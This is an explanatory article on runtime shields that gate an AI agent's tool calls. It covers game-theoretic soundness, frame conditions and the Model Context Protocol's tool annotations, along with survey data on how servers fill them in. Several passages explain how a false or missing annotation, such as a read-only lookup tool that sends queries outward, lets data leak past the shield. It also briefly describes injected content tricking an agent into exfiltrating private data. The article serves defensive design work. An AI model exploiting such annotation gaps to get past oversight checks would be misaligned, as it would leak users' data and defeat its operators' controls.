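# Where shields for AI agents get their knowledge of what tools do

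## What a shield needs to know about a tool

A tool-using AI agent is a large language model connected to software that carries out its requests. The model receives a task in ordinary words, requests that a function be run, reads the result and makes the next request, until the task is done. These functions are the agent's tools. They can read files, send emails, book flights or move money. A tool's effects are the changes that a call to it makes outside the conversation, including sending data to an outside computer. Some effects are permanent, such as the deletion of a database that has no backup.

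A shield is a program that stands between the agent and its tools. It checks every proposed call before the call runs, and blocks it if a forbidden outcome could follow. Many filters do something similar, some by asking a second language model for a verdict, but a shield in the strict sense comes with a proof that the forbidden outcome will not occur, whatever the agent proposes and whatever the tools return. The proof is about an abstraction, a finite model of the situations the agent can be in and how each tool call can change them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the abstraction misdescribes a tool, the proof is still valid for the abstraction, but it no longer applies to the tool the agent is using. A shield's worth therefore depends on where its description of each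 tool comes from and how accurate that description is.

### The game behind a shield

Shields come from the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea, taken from earlier work on control software, to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the learner's surroundings. The computation does not use the learner's inner workings, so the method also suits language models, whose inner workings nobody can fully analyze.

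The computation treats the situation as a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, picks the outcome from those the abstraction allows. This order of moves follows Könighofer and colleagues and fits tool calls better than that of Alshiekh and colleagues, who let the environment move first in each round. Real file systems and mail servers aren't opponents, but treating them as one covers every outcome, including the improbable ones.

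Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve the game by working backwards. Start with the set of unsafe states, those in which the forbidden thing has happened. Add every state in which each available action has at least one outcome inside the set, since from there the environment can force the agent in. Repeat until the set stops growing. The states left outside form the winning region, W, and the shield follows from it directly:

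permitted(s) = { a : every outcome of action a in state s lies in W }

The backward pass lets a shield act before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 liters and must not overflow. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the valve from opening once the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and the abstraction includes the case where no water leaves the tank in that time.

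Tool calls fit the same scheme. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for agents that must follow written procedures, such as a company's rules for booking travel. In its game, the agent's moves are tool calls and the environment's moves are the results. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the agent's transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. It also adds an action, HALT, that hands control to a human and is available in every state. Such an action makes the game almost trivial. The agent can halt safely from any state that isn't already unsafe, so the winning region is everything except the unsafe states, and the shield only needs to know the possible outcomes of the next call.

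The rules a shield can enforce are also limited. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate that decides before irreversible calls and never interferes with compliant behavior can enforce only safety rules. A safety rule is one whose every violation happens at a definite moment, such as a daily cap on transfers or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is also a safety rule, but enforcing it requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and that judgment can be wrong. Ray notes that shields need facts that a program can check reliably.

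### When the abstraction is good enough

Write α(s) for the abstract state that stands for the real state s. The real state might be the full contents of a computer together with everything that has ever left it, and α(s) the answers to three or four questions about it. The abstraction is sound if it meets this condition:

if a real call a can take s to s′, then the abstraction contains the step from α(s) to α(s′) under a.

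Two lesser conditions go with it. The abstraction must start where the real system starts, and every forbidden real state must correspond to an abstract state that counts as unsafe. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014), a paper on the automatic design of circuit controllers, uses these same requirements. Together they imply that a controller that wins the abstract game also wins the real one.

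The reasoning is short. Suppose the current real state s has α(s) in W. The shield lets a call through only if all its abstract outcomes lie in W. The call runs, and reality moves to some s′. By the soundness condition α(s′) is one of the outcomes that the shield checked, so it lies in W, so s′ is not forbidden, and the same argument covers the next call. If even one real step has no counterpart, the argument stops at that step, because the shield never checked the place where reality has gone. (The argument also supposes that the shield can tell which outcome occurred. If it cannot, it has to carry all of them forward and permit only the calls that are safe from each.)

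Alshiekh and colleagues make the same demand. The abstraction may be coarse, but it has to be "conservative", meaning that it accepts every run the real environment can produce. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, their game counts the play as won by the agent. This is reasonable inside the method, since otherwise the shield would have to guard against physically impossible events. But it leaves the shield with no obligations after the first unforeseen step. They prove that the system can break the rule only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong.

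Every real step needs an abstract counterpart, but an abstract step need not correspond to a real one. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues use this to check hardware designs in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their abstraction includes a step between two abstract states whenever at least one real state in the first can step to a real state in the second, so it can allow behaviors that the design lacks. Any rule about all runs that holds in the abstraction therefore also holds in the design. A violation found in the abstraction may be a false alarm, because the design may not allow it, and in that case they refine the abstraction until the false alarm disappears. In a shield, a false alarm of this kind would stop the agent from making a harmless call.

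### Why a list of effects is not enough

To build the abstraction, someone has to supply a declaration of each tool's effects, which the shield takes as input. The obvious form is a list. For a tool that reads files, the list might contain a single effect, that the agent has read a secret file.

A list of a tool's effects is useless to a shield by itself, because it leaves every unlisted fact open. Suppose the abstraction tracks ten yes-or-no facts and the declaration for a file-reading tool settles one of them. The other nine could each go either way, so one file read has 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. If one of those nine facts is whether a payment has gone out, then it has gone out in half of the outcomes. A shield that relied only on such lists would block this tool everywhere, and nearly every other tool too. The shield also needs a frame condition, which is a statement of what the call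 leaves unchanged. If the condition is that every unlisted fact stays as it was, only one of the 512 outcomes remains possible.

Programmers had trouble specifying what a procedure leaves unchanged long before there were AI agents. In their 1993 paper *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued that formal specifications were long and awkward because they lacked a way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else". They connected this to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. *The Frame Problem* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes that problem as the challenge of representing an action's effects without spelling out a large number of obvious non-effects. The encyclopedia's current entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved for logic-based AI.

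The default "nothing else changes" is a convenient notation, but it also implies that the tool leaves alone every fact the declaration's author did not think of. An empty list is then the strongest possible declaration, because it means that the tool changes nothing. The shield receives the same empty list whether the developer studied the code and found no changes or left the field blank in a hurry.

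### Two kinds of effect, two kinds of error

Declarations can err by omission or by addition, and which of the two is dangerous depends on the kind of effect.

A possible effect is one that a call may have. If the abstraction omits one, it lacks a real outcome and the proof fails. Adding an effect that the tool never has leaves the proof intact but restricts the agent more than necessary. Baheri and Wei's shield needs to know in advance the set of states a call might lead to, and they state that enlarging this set is always safe, while omitting a possible state breaks the guarantee. The same holds for safety rules in general. Schneider observed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that ruling out additional executions never violates such a rule, although in the limiting case the system does nothing.

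Other effects unlock later calls. For example, a rule may let the agent delete a database only after making a backup, and the declaration of a tool called make_backup may state that a successful call always leaves a backup. This is a guaranteed effect, and it reverses which errors in the declaration are dangerous. Omitting a guarantee that holds is a nuisance, because the shield keeps blocking the deletion. Declaring one that doesn't hold is dangerous, because make_backup might report success after writing an empty archive to a full disk. The shield would then allow the deletion, and the data would be lost.

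The soundness condition is the same in both cases. Declaring that a backup always exists after the call removes the outcome "call finished, still no backup" from the model. If that outcome can really occur, a real step has no counterpart in the model, just as when a declaration omits a harmful effect. *A Simpler Alternative*, a 2022 paper on simplifying models of this type, explains the underlying relation informally by comparing the strength of the players. For a strategy to carry over from one system to another, the first system's environment must be at least as powerful as the second's, and its controller no more powerful. Omitting a harmful effect makes the abstract environment too weak, while a false credit makes the agent too strong because it gives the agent a guaranteed way of producing backups that it does not really have.

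Credits of this sort are common in procedures. In the travel example of Anand and colleagues, the agent must check a route's distance before booking anything on it, and it may not end the task until a booking has succeeded. A booking can fail in their example, so the shield counts only one whose result confirms success. The credit therefore depends on the tool's reply. If the reply confirms a reservation that the airline never recorded, the shield lets the agent finish, and the traveler has no ticket. A credit can also expire without the shield detecting it. If a clean-up tool erases an earlier backup and the tool's frame condition doesn't account for the deletion, the shield still treats the backup as available.

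### An example in full

Suppose the rule is that nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read a secret file. Schneider drew almost this rule as an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", where the second state allows no step that sends a message. The rule restricts the order of steps, regardless of what the messages contain. A rule that only the secret itself must not leak would be closer to what the owner wants, but Schneider showed that a program watching a single run cannot enforce exactly that, because whether information flows from one place to another cannot be determined from one run alone. The program can enforce a stricter rule instead. Before Schneider's diagram can be used, somebody must also sort the system's steps into those that send messages and those that do not. For an agent's tools, the declarations provide this classification.

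The abstraction needs four states:

- *clean*: the agent has read no secret file;
- *tainted*: the agent has read a secret file, and nothing has left the machine since;
- *leaked*: something has left the machine after the reading, which is the forbidden outcome;
- *stopped*: the run has ended without a leak.

The example has four tools. For simplicity, read_file always opens a secret file, so it changes the state from clean to tainted and leaves tainted unchanged. (A finer abstraction would distinguish calls by file path.) The tool send_mail leaves clean unchanged and changes tainted to leaked. The tool stop changes clean or tainted to stopped. The fourth tool, lookup, takes a term and returns a definition. Its developer declares it free of effects, but it sends the query text to an outside service, so it behaves exactly like send_mail.

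The backward computation begins with the set {leaked}. Neither clean nor tainted joins it, because stop has no outcome in the set from either state. The set therefore never grows, and W consists of clean, tainted and stopped. W is the same under every declaration of lookup considered here, so the declarations matter only when the shield checks the outcomes of lookup.

Under the false declaration, lookup never changes the state. Under the true one, it leaves a clean state clean but turns a tainted state into a leaked one. A wary administrator might instead write an over-cautious declaration that lookup may read any file and may send data out, in any order. A single call from the clean state could then end in clean, in tainted or, if it reads a secret and then sends data out, in leaked.

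| Declaration of lookup | Permitted in clean | Permitted in tainted |
|---|---|---|
| False: no effects | read_file, lookup, send_mail, stop | read_file, lookup, stop |
| True: sends the query out | read_file, lookup, send_mail, stop | read_file, stop |
| Over-cautious: may read any file and send data out | read_file, send_mail, stop | read_file, stop |

Under the false declaration, an agent can break the rule by calling `read_file` and then `lookup`. After the first call, both the abstraction and the real system are in state `tainted`. The shield then checks `lookup` and allows it, because its only declared outcome is `tainted`, which lies in W. The query leaves the machine, and the real system is now in `leaked`. This can happen without any ill will, for example when an agent finds an unfamiliar company name in a confidential contract and looks it up, which sends the name to an outside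 party.

The shield cannot detect this. Its record still reads tainted, so it keeps permitting lookup, and each call sends out more data. Meanwhile it keeps blocking send_mail, so the rule appears to be in force to anyone who reads the log. The shield misses the leak because of where it sits. According to a survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can see and which effects it can block. A shield that watches calls sees the call to lookup and the definition that comes back, but not the query that leaves from inside the tool. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a checkpoint of this type and promises that the same call, policies and trusted state will produce the same decision. It explicitly excludes the behavior of the software behind the tool from that promise.

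The false and true declarations permit the same calls in the clean state, where the agent has not yet read a secret and sending a query breaks no rule. The omission is therefore harmless in that state, and it would be harmless in every state if the rule were only about deleting files. Whether a declaration is good enough depends on the rule as well as the tool. The over-cautious declaration never leads to a leak, but it prevents the agent from looking anything up at any time. Under the true declaration, an agent can still look up a definition and then read the secret file.

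The error is harder to find if lookup keeps a local store of past answers and contacts the outside service only for new terms. The true declaration then gives two outcomes in tainted, one harmless and one forbidden. The shield still permits the same calls, because one forbidden outcome is enough to block a call. But a tester who happened to try only stored terms would see no effect and confirm the false declaration in good faith.

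A shield gets declarations about a tool from several sources, most commonly the developer's own description. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard that lets servers offer tools to AI applications, adds optional true-or-false hints about a tool's behavior, which the server fills in itself. Researchers also infer contracts, which are precise statements of a tool's preconditions and effects. *Contract2Tool* (2026) infers them from documentation and from records of the state before and after successful calls. Other work, such as *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), tests a contract against the running tool and treats a mismatch as a possible fault in either the advertised text or the code.

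## The Model Context Protocol's hints about tool behavior

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is the program that supplies tools, and a host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. (The protocol's documents often use "client" for the part of the host that communicates with the server.) The host requests the list of tools with tools/list, and the server returns an entry for each one. At that point, all the host's information about a new tool comes from the server.

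Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification on this subject, lists what an entry contains. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary words and a schema that fixes which arguments it accepts. The entry may also include a schema for the results and a set of annotations about the tool's behavior. The schemas constrain the data that goes in and comes out, but not what happens in between. The description may well mention effects, but in prose that a program cannot reliably interpret. That leaves the annotations as the only account of effects that a shield can read directly. Take the dictionary tool of the earlier example, which sends its queries to an outside service although its developer declares it free of effects. Its entry might look like this:

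```json
{
  "name": "lookup",
  "description": "Returns the definition of a term.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "term": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["term"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since its March 2025 revision. One of them, title, is only a display name. The other four are optional true-or-false hints, which MCP's schema reference defines as follows.

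| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | Its updates only add things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | A repeated call may have a further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | Its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | true |

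The hints destructiveHint and idempotentHint have a meaning only when readOnlyHint is false. A read-only tool modifies nothing, so neither value of destructiveHint adds information about it. Servers often set the hint anyway. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in which destructiveHint was present on 65.8% of tools but applicable to only 12.9%. If a server marks a tool as both read-only and destructive, a host that strictly follows the definitions will ignore the warning. A shield would do better to treat the tool as destructive.

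All four defaults are cautious. A host should assume that a tool without annotations may modify its environment, make destructive changes, have further effects if called again and interact with outside systems. A developer who skips the fields therefore promises nothing, whereas leaving a plain list of effects empty would declare that the tool changes nothing.

The definition of "read-only" leaves some room for interpretation. The schema reference refers only to the tool's own environment, but Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation of the official C# kit, adds that read-only tools don't create, update or delete data "in any system". A web search hardly meets that stricter definition if the search engine logs the query. Under the looser definition, a tool can be accurately labeled read-only and still send data out. The lookup tool's readOnlyHint, for example, is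 defensible, and the false statement in its entry is the openWorldHint.

The newest revision of the specification, dated July 28, 2026, rebuilt much of the protocol. The changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026) range from the removal of sessions to new error codes, but none concerns the hints. One change helps shields indirectly, because a server may no longer offer different tools on different connections. A shield can therefore compute its model once for a given list of tools and set of permissions, though it has to recompute the model if the list later changes.

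### The dispute over trust

According to the Model Context Protocol's page on tools, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), likewise advised treating descriptions of tool behavior as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. The schema reference adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from a server they don't trust.

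The condition came out of an argument when the annotations were first proposed, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers recounted on the project's blog in March 2026. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, agreed during the review that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client would use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, make distrust the default, and let each client decide how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

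The compromise doesn't specify how a server becomes trusted. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for a security extension, points out that existing safeguards don't establish whether a server is fit to supply tools. An encrypted connection confirms only that the host has reached the address it asked for, and a login confirms only that the user may use the server. According to the maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted and make no finer distinctions.

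A client can also keep relying on a tool's hints after the tool has changed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since they approved it. A server can load new code at run time without changing its list of tools, so nothing prompts the host to check the hints again.

### The case for the hints and the case against

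In the same post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers say a host can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent tries to use a deletion tool, the host can show what is about to be deleted. They also suggest that trust in the hints can vary by server, since a company that runs its own servers behind a login has more reason to believe their hints than someone who installs a server found on the internet. The hints can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as a ban on open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The maintainers argue that the hints don't need to be perfectly trustworthy for this if the engine checks them against other signals.

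They acknowledge that an untrusted server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. They therefore test a proposed annotation by whether it would remain useful even if some servers got it wrong. An annotation that passes is a hint, which helps inform a decision. If its value depends on its being true, it is a contract and belongs in the parts of the system that can enforce it.

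Some of the existing hints don't easily pass this test. The maintainers give the example of a client that skips the confirmation dialog when a tool has a readOnlyHint, and they concede that this makes sense only if the client trusts the hint. If the hint is wrong, the tool could delete something without the user's confirmation.

In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, a developer writing as gyorgy describes an annotation as text that the server's author typed into a definition, with no signature, no outside check and no analysis of what the tool does. Nothing in the protocol distinguishes a server that annotates carefully from one that lies. In gyorgy's view, the hints help a host build a better interface after it has decided whether to trust the server, but many developers mistake them for a permission system like Unix file permissions.

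Both sides say that the hints enforce nothing and that the real guarantees should come from elsewhere. They disagree about how much a policy engine may rely on the hints, and the answer depends on whether a hint makes the engine stricter or more lenient. The model behind a shield makes this distinction exact.

### What each hint does to a shield's model

Let O be the set of abstract outcomes that the shield's model allows for a call in a given state, and R the set that the real tool can actually produce. The abstraction is sound if every member of R is also in O. Suppose the shield starts with a worst-case O, in which the call may do anything the model can represent. A hint with its cautious value then changes nothing, because O already contains every outcome. A hint with its permissive value invites the shield to delete transitions:

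- readOnlyHint = true deletes every transition in which the call creates, changes or removes something in the tool's environment. The transitions in which data leaves must stay.
- destructiveHint = false deletes the transitions that remove or overwrite something, and keeps those that add.
- idempotentHint = true deletes the transitions in which an immediate repeat of a call changes the state further. To use it, the model has to remember which call came last and with which arguments. If another tool has changed the same data in between, the repeat may have an effect after all.
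- openWorldHint = false deletes the transitions in which the call exchanges data with outsiders. This covers both a secret that goes out and a planted instruction that comes in.

The permissive values are all frame conditions, since they describe what a call leaves unchanged, while the cautious values all describe possible effects. None of the four hints describes a guaranteed effect, so a shield cannot use them to tell whether a backup exists or a booking went through. Rules that make one call depend on the success of another need a different source.

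If a hint leads the shield to delete a set D of outcomes, the remaining model is sound only if R contains nothing from D. That condition is the content of the hint itself, so the proof now depends on the server's hint being correct. With lookup, the false openWorldHint leads the shield to delete the outcome *leaked*, which allows the leak described earlier.

Adding outcomes to O carries no such risk, because it never breaks soundness, whoever suggested them. Suppose an administrator has studied a tool and modeled it as read-only, and a new version of the server marks it destructive. The shield can add the destructive transitions at once, even if the server is untrusted. A server that falsely marks its tool destructive can at worst get that tool blocked. Hosmer's advice to ignore untrusted annotations is therefore stricter than soundness requires.

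Trusting the server does not restore the proof either. The specification permits a host to act on a trusted server's hints, but the soundness condition requires the hints to be true, and honest developers make mistakes. The shield can then guarantee only that if certain hints on certain tools are correct, the forbidden outcome will not occur. This guarantee is still useful because an administrator can check the hints it depends on.

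The server and the shield may also mean different things by "outside". The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that "external" might mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A server inside a company network may truthfully declare a closed world while it passes data between the company's computers. If the shield's rule is that nothing may leave the machine, relying on that declaration will make it delete a transition that really happens.

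Current hosts make little use of the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced in source code how 41 open-source hosts and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 39 of them a destructive hint changed nothing, because the host either asks the user anyway or never asks. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, decides from the annotations, and it asks unless a tool is marked either read-only and non-destructive or non-destructive and closed-world. VS Code ignores the destructive hint but skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. The maintainers had called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, which may be true, but few of these hosts use annotations that way.

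Yao and colleagues paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with the 25 end-user applications in their set. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the call would run with no enforced human approval. That figure would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the cautious defaults by prompting for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that carry a permissive hint, so they are another form of the wrongful deletions of the shield's model. The 5.4% covers only tools that a rule-based search had flagged as possibly destructive. Including the ones it missed raises the figure across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. Following the defaults would also raise the share of harmless tools that trigger a prompt in the applications from 32.5% to 82.6%. A prompt disrupts work less than a shield's refusal, so a shield that treated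 every unannotated tool as the defaults prescribe would interfere even more.

### What the hints cannot express

Even complete and accurate hints would be too coarse for many rules. To enforce the earlier example rule, that nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read a secret file, a shield needs to know which calls read secrets, and no hint covers this. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a personal blog post on Codex CLI, observes that a tool marked read-only and closed-world could still read passwords from local files. A clock would have the same hints as a password reader, so a shield that relied on hints alone would have to assume that every tool may read a secret. It would then block every open-world tool after the first call of any kind.

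The hints also apply to a tool as a whole, whatever its arguments. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, gives the example of a tool called manage_files that can either read or delete, depending on an argument. Its server must mark it destructive because the hint has to cover the worst case, and a shield would then refuse harmless reads along with deletions.

The hints also don't cover reversibility. destructiveHint comes close, but it separates destructive updates from additive ones, regardless of whether a user can undo them. Overwriting a document is destructive even if the system keeps every earlier version. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but nobody can take it back.

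openWorldHint combines several questions about where data goes into one value. It does not identify the recipient or distinguish a tool that fetches web pages from one that posts to them. That distinction matters because rules about leaks concern outgoing data, while rules about planted instructions concern incoming data.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers also note a different kind of limit, which is that the annotations on one tool cannot show the danger of combining it with others. They cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Anyone who controls some of the untrusted content can then trick the model into sending the private data out. A tool that searches emails is harmless or dangerous depending on what else the agent can call. This limit is less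 of a problem for a shield than for a dialog box, because a shield's states record what earlier calls have done. The shield only needs each declaration to specify which of the three capabilities a tool supplies, but the current hints indicate at most that a tool has contact with the outside.

### Proposals for a richer vocabulary

Changes to the protocol go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In March 2026 the maintainers counted five open SEPs about annotations, including proposals for a secretHint and an unsafeOutputHint. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft now discusses such proposals. The group's founding document, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, asks whether a few well-defined hints are better than a rich vocabulary. The maintainers favor restraint. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, replied to an early draft of a broad proposal,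 now SEP-1984, that it was unclear how the new annotations would change a client's behavior. In late November 2026, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained none about annotations.

SEP-1862, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (username SamMorrowDrums), proposes a request called tools/resolve, which lets a client submit the arguments it intends to use and receive hints for that particular call. For manage_files with the action "read", the server would mark the call as read-only. A shield could then keep the worst-case model in general and delete transitions for one call at a time. But it would still be relying on the server's answer to be true, and as gyorgy notes, a server that falsifies its list of tools can just as easily falsify this answer.

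SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with OpenAI, is the most relevant to leaks because it labels data as well as tools. A server could mark a result as private, sensitive, or showing signs of malicious activity, and could attribute it to a source. Propagation rules would keep the marks on sensitive data for the rest of the session, so a host could refuse to pass private data to an open-world tool. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) submitted a trial implementation, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which also covers the destinations of inputs and outputs and the severity of a call's outcome.

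With these labels, a shield could apply the secret-file rule using the protocol's own terms. A private mark on a result would move the model from *clean* to *tainted*, and openWorldHint would identify the calls that could then lead to *leaked*. The mark arrives after the call, but early enough to restrict the next one. A shield can accept a private mark from any server, because the mark only makes the shield stricter. But if the shield treats a missing mark as "not private", it again relies on the server to rule out an outcome, and the model will stay in *clean* if a server fails to label a salary file.

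A research project outside the protocol goes further on resources. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool declares one of four effects. A pure tool only performs a calculation on the inputs in the call. A read tool consults the simulated world without changing it. A write tool makes a change that somebody can correct later, and a destructive tool makes one that nobody can undo. They distinguish write tools from destructive ones by their consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A separate flag indicates whether repeating a call changes anything.

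Each tool also declares footprints, which are patterns that name the resources it reads and writes. For example, update_event reads and writes event:{event_id}, with the call's argument filled in, and find_events reads event:\*, meaning all events. For a shield, these footprints would be a much better frame condition than any MCP hint. A call that updates event 7 can change only event 7. If an argument is unknown when the analysis runs, it becomes a wildcard that matches everything, which errs on the safe side by enlarging the set of possible changes.

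Kovalenko and Redchych use the declarations without a shield, to train small language models and to check recorded runs. Their checker replays a run and tests whether the user confirmed each destructive call, whether the agent repeated any write it should not have, and whether it read the relevant state before changing it. In one set of test tasks, the checker counted 94 times that an untrained model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation, with no human or second model as judge.

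EffectWorld's vocabulary also fails to cover data that leaves through a query. Under its definitions, lookup would be a read tool because it changes no state and reaches no person, and the outgoing search term would go unrecorded. A careful author could list the outside service as a resource that the tool writes to, but none of the four effects prompts this. Kovalenko and Redchych say such declarations take little effort, at one effect, one flag and one footprint pattern per tool, but they were describing a simulation they had built themselves. An MCP server's developer would have to write the patterns for code that changes with new releases, and a host could check a footprint no better than it can check a readOnlyHint.

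## How the hints are filled in across published tools

All four hints are optional, so a shield can use a hint only if the server supplies it. Two studies from 2026 measured what servers supply. One collected the hints of almost 100,000 tools but did not examine what the tools do. The other compared hints with source code for a few hundred tools, which gives a rough idea of how often a dangerous tool has a reassuring hint.

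### A census of remote servers

The Model Context Protocol's official registry is a public list where developers announce their servers. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the format has no place for one. Counting hints therefore requires contacting the servers directly.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov collected published tools and recorded whether each hint on each tool was true, false or missing. Their snapshot of the registry, taken on July 27, 2026, held 18,688 distinct servers. They left out the 9,454 that had no remote address, since querying those would have meant running strangers' code. They sent the other 9,234 a tools/list request without logging in. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools and a median of 11 per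 server. Nearly all the rest failed to connect.

At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools. But a single publisher accounts for 45.0% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

The publisher also accounts for most of the tools with the most common combination of hints. Four hints with three possible values each allow 81 combinations, but 39.9% of all tools are marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without the publisher's tools, that share falls to 7.3%, which implies that about four in five of the publisher's tools have this combination. If it is wrong for some of them, a shield that trusted it could repeat the same mistake across thousands of tools.

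Other servers vary their hints, though not much. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints. But the median server that sets any hints gives the same combination to 79.4% of its tools.

destructiveHint is both set and meaningful on 12.9% of tools. This group consists of the 3.1% of all tools that are marked as destructive and the 9.8% that are marked as possibly modifying things but never destroying anything. These shares barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded. The 9.8% matter most to a shield, because the hint on those tools removes destructive outcomes that the model would otherwise contain.

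Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their census shows what servers declare but not whether it is true. They also do not infer what the developers intended, and a hint filled in by a publisher's template looks the same as one a developer chose after studying the code.

### Local servers and the rules of directories

The census omits servers that run on the user's own machine. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers 400 such servers, drawn at random from packages on npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each one once, and 195 started and answered. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. In an earlier set of 24 hand-picked servers, the figure was 41.5%, so studies of well-known servers make the hints look more common than they are.

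Afsar also found that 72 of the 194 servers with at least one tool annotated every tool, and the other 122 annotated none. Developers seem to decide once per server whether to add annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports far fewer annotations in another sample, where 325 of 1,856 tools had them.

| Sample | Tools | Share without hints |
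|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same without the dominant publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Local servers, random draw | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 82.5% |

One reason to fill in the hints is that Anthropic and OpenAI require them. Anthropic, which created the protocol, runs a directory of servers for its Claude applications and requires every tool in it to have a title and the applicable hint. Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, a page of answers for developers, lists missing annotations as the top reason for rejection, at 30% of cases. OpenAI requires explicit values for readOnlyHint, openWorldHint and destructiveHint, with a written justification for each.

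These rules do more to ensure that hints are present than that they are accurate. OpenAI's reviewers check accuracy at least sometimes. In a forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection notice saying that some annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers test each tool only for servers that it selects for a higher "Verified" label. Its directory also helps shields by rejecting any tool that accepts both read and write requests, so a developer has to split something like manage_files into separate tools, each with its own hints.

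### Destructive tools read from source code

Yao and colleagues checked whether the hints on destructive tools matched what the tools actually do, although their main question was whether a human gets to approve a destructive call.

The study started from the 17,554 registry repositories on GitHub that were public, active, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. It sampled the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based extractor, which read the code without running it, found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. A tool could be flagged for a verb such as "delete" or "send" in its name, a destructive hint, a description that mentions permanence, or a confirmation step in its code. After setting aside 100 tools used to develop the extractor, the study drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading.

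Two language models from different companies then independently labeled each tool. A tool counted as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models also recorded what confirmation the server itself required. Their destructiveness labels matched for 89% of the tools, and a third model reread the code to settle the disagreements. The final count was 269 destructive tools.

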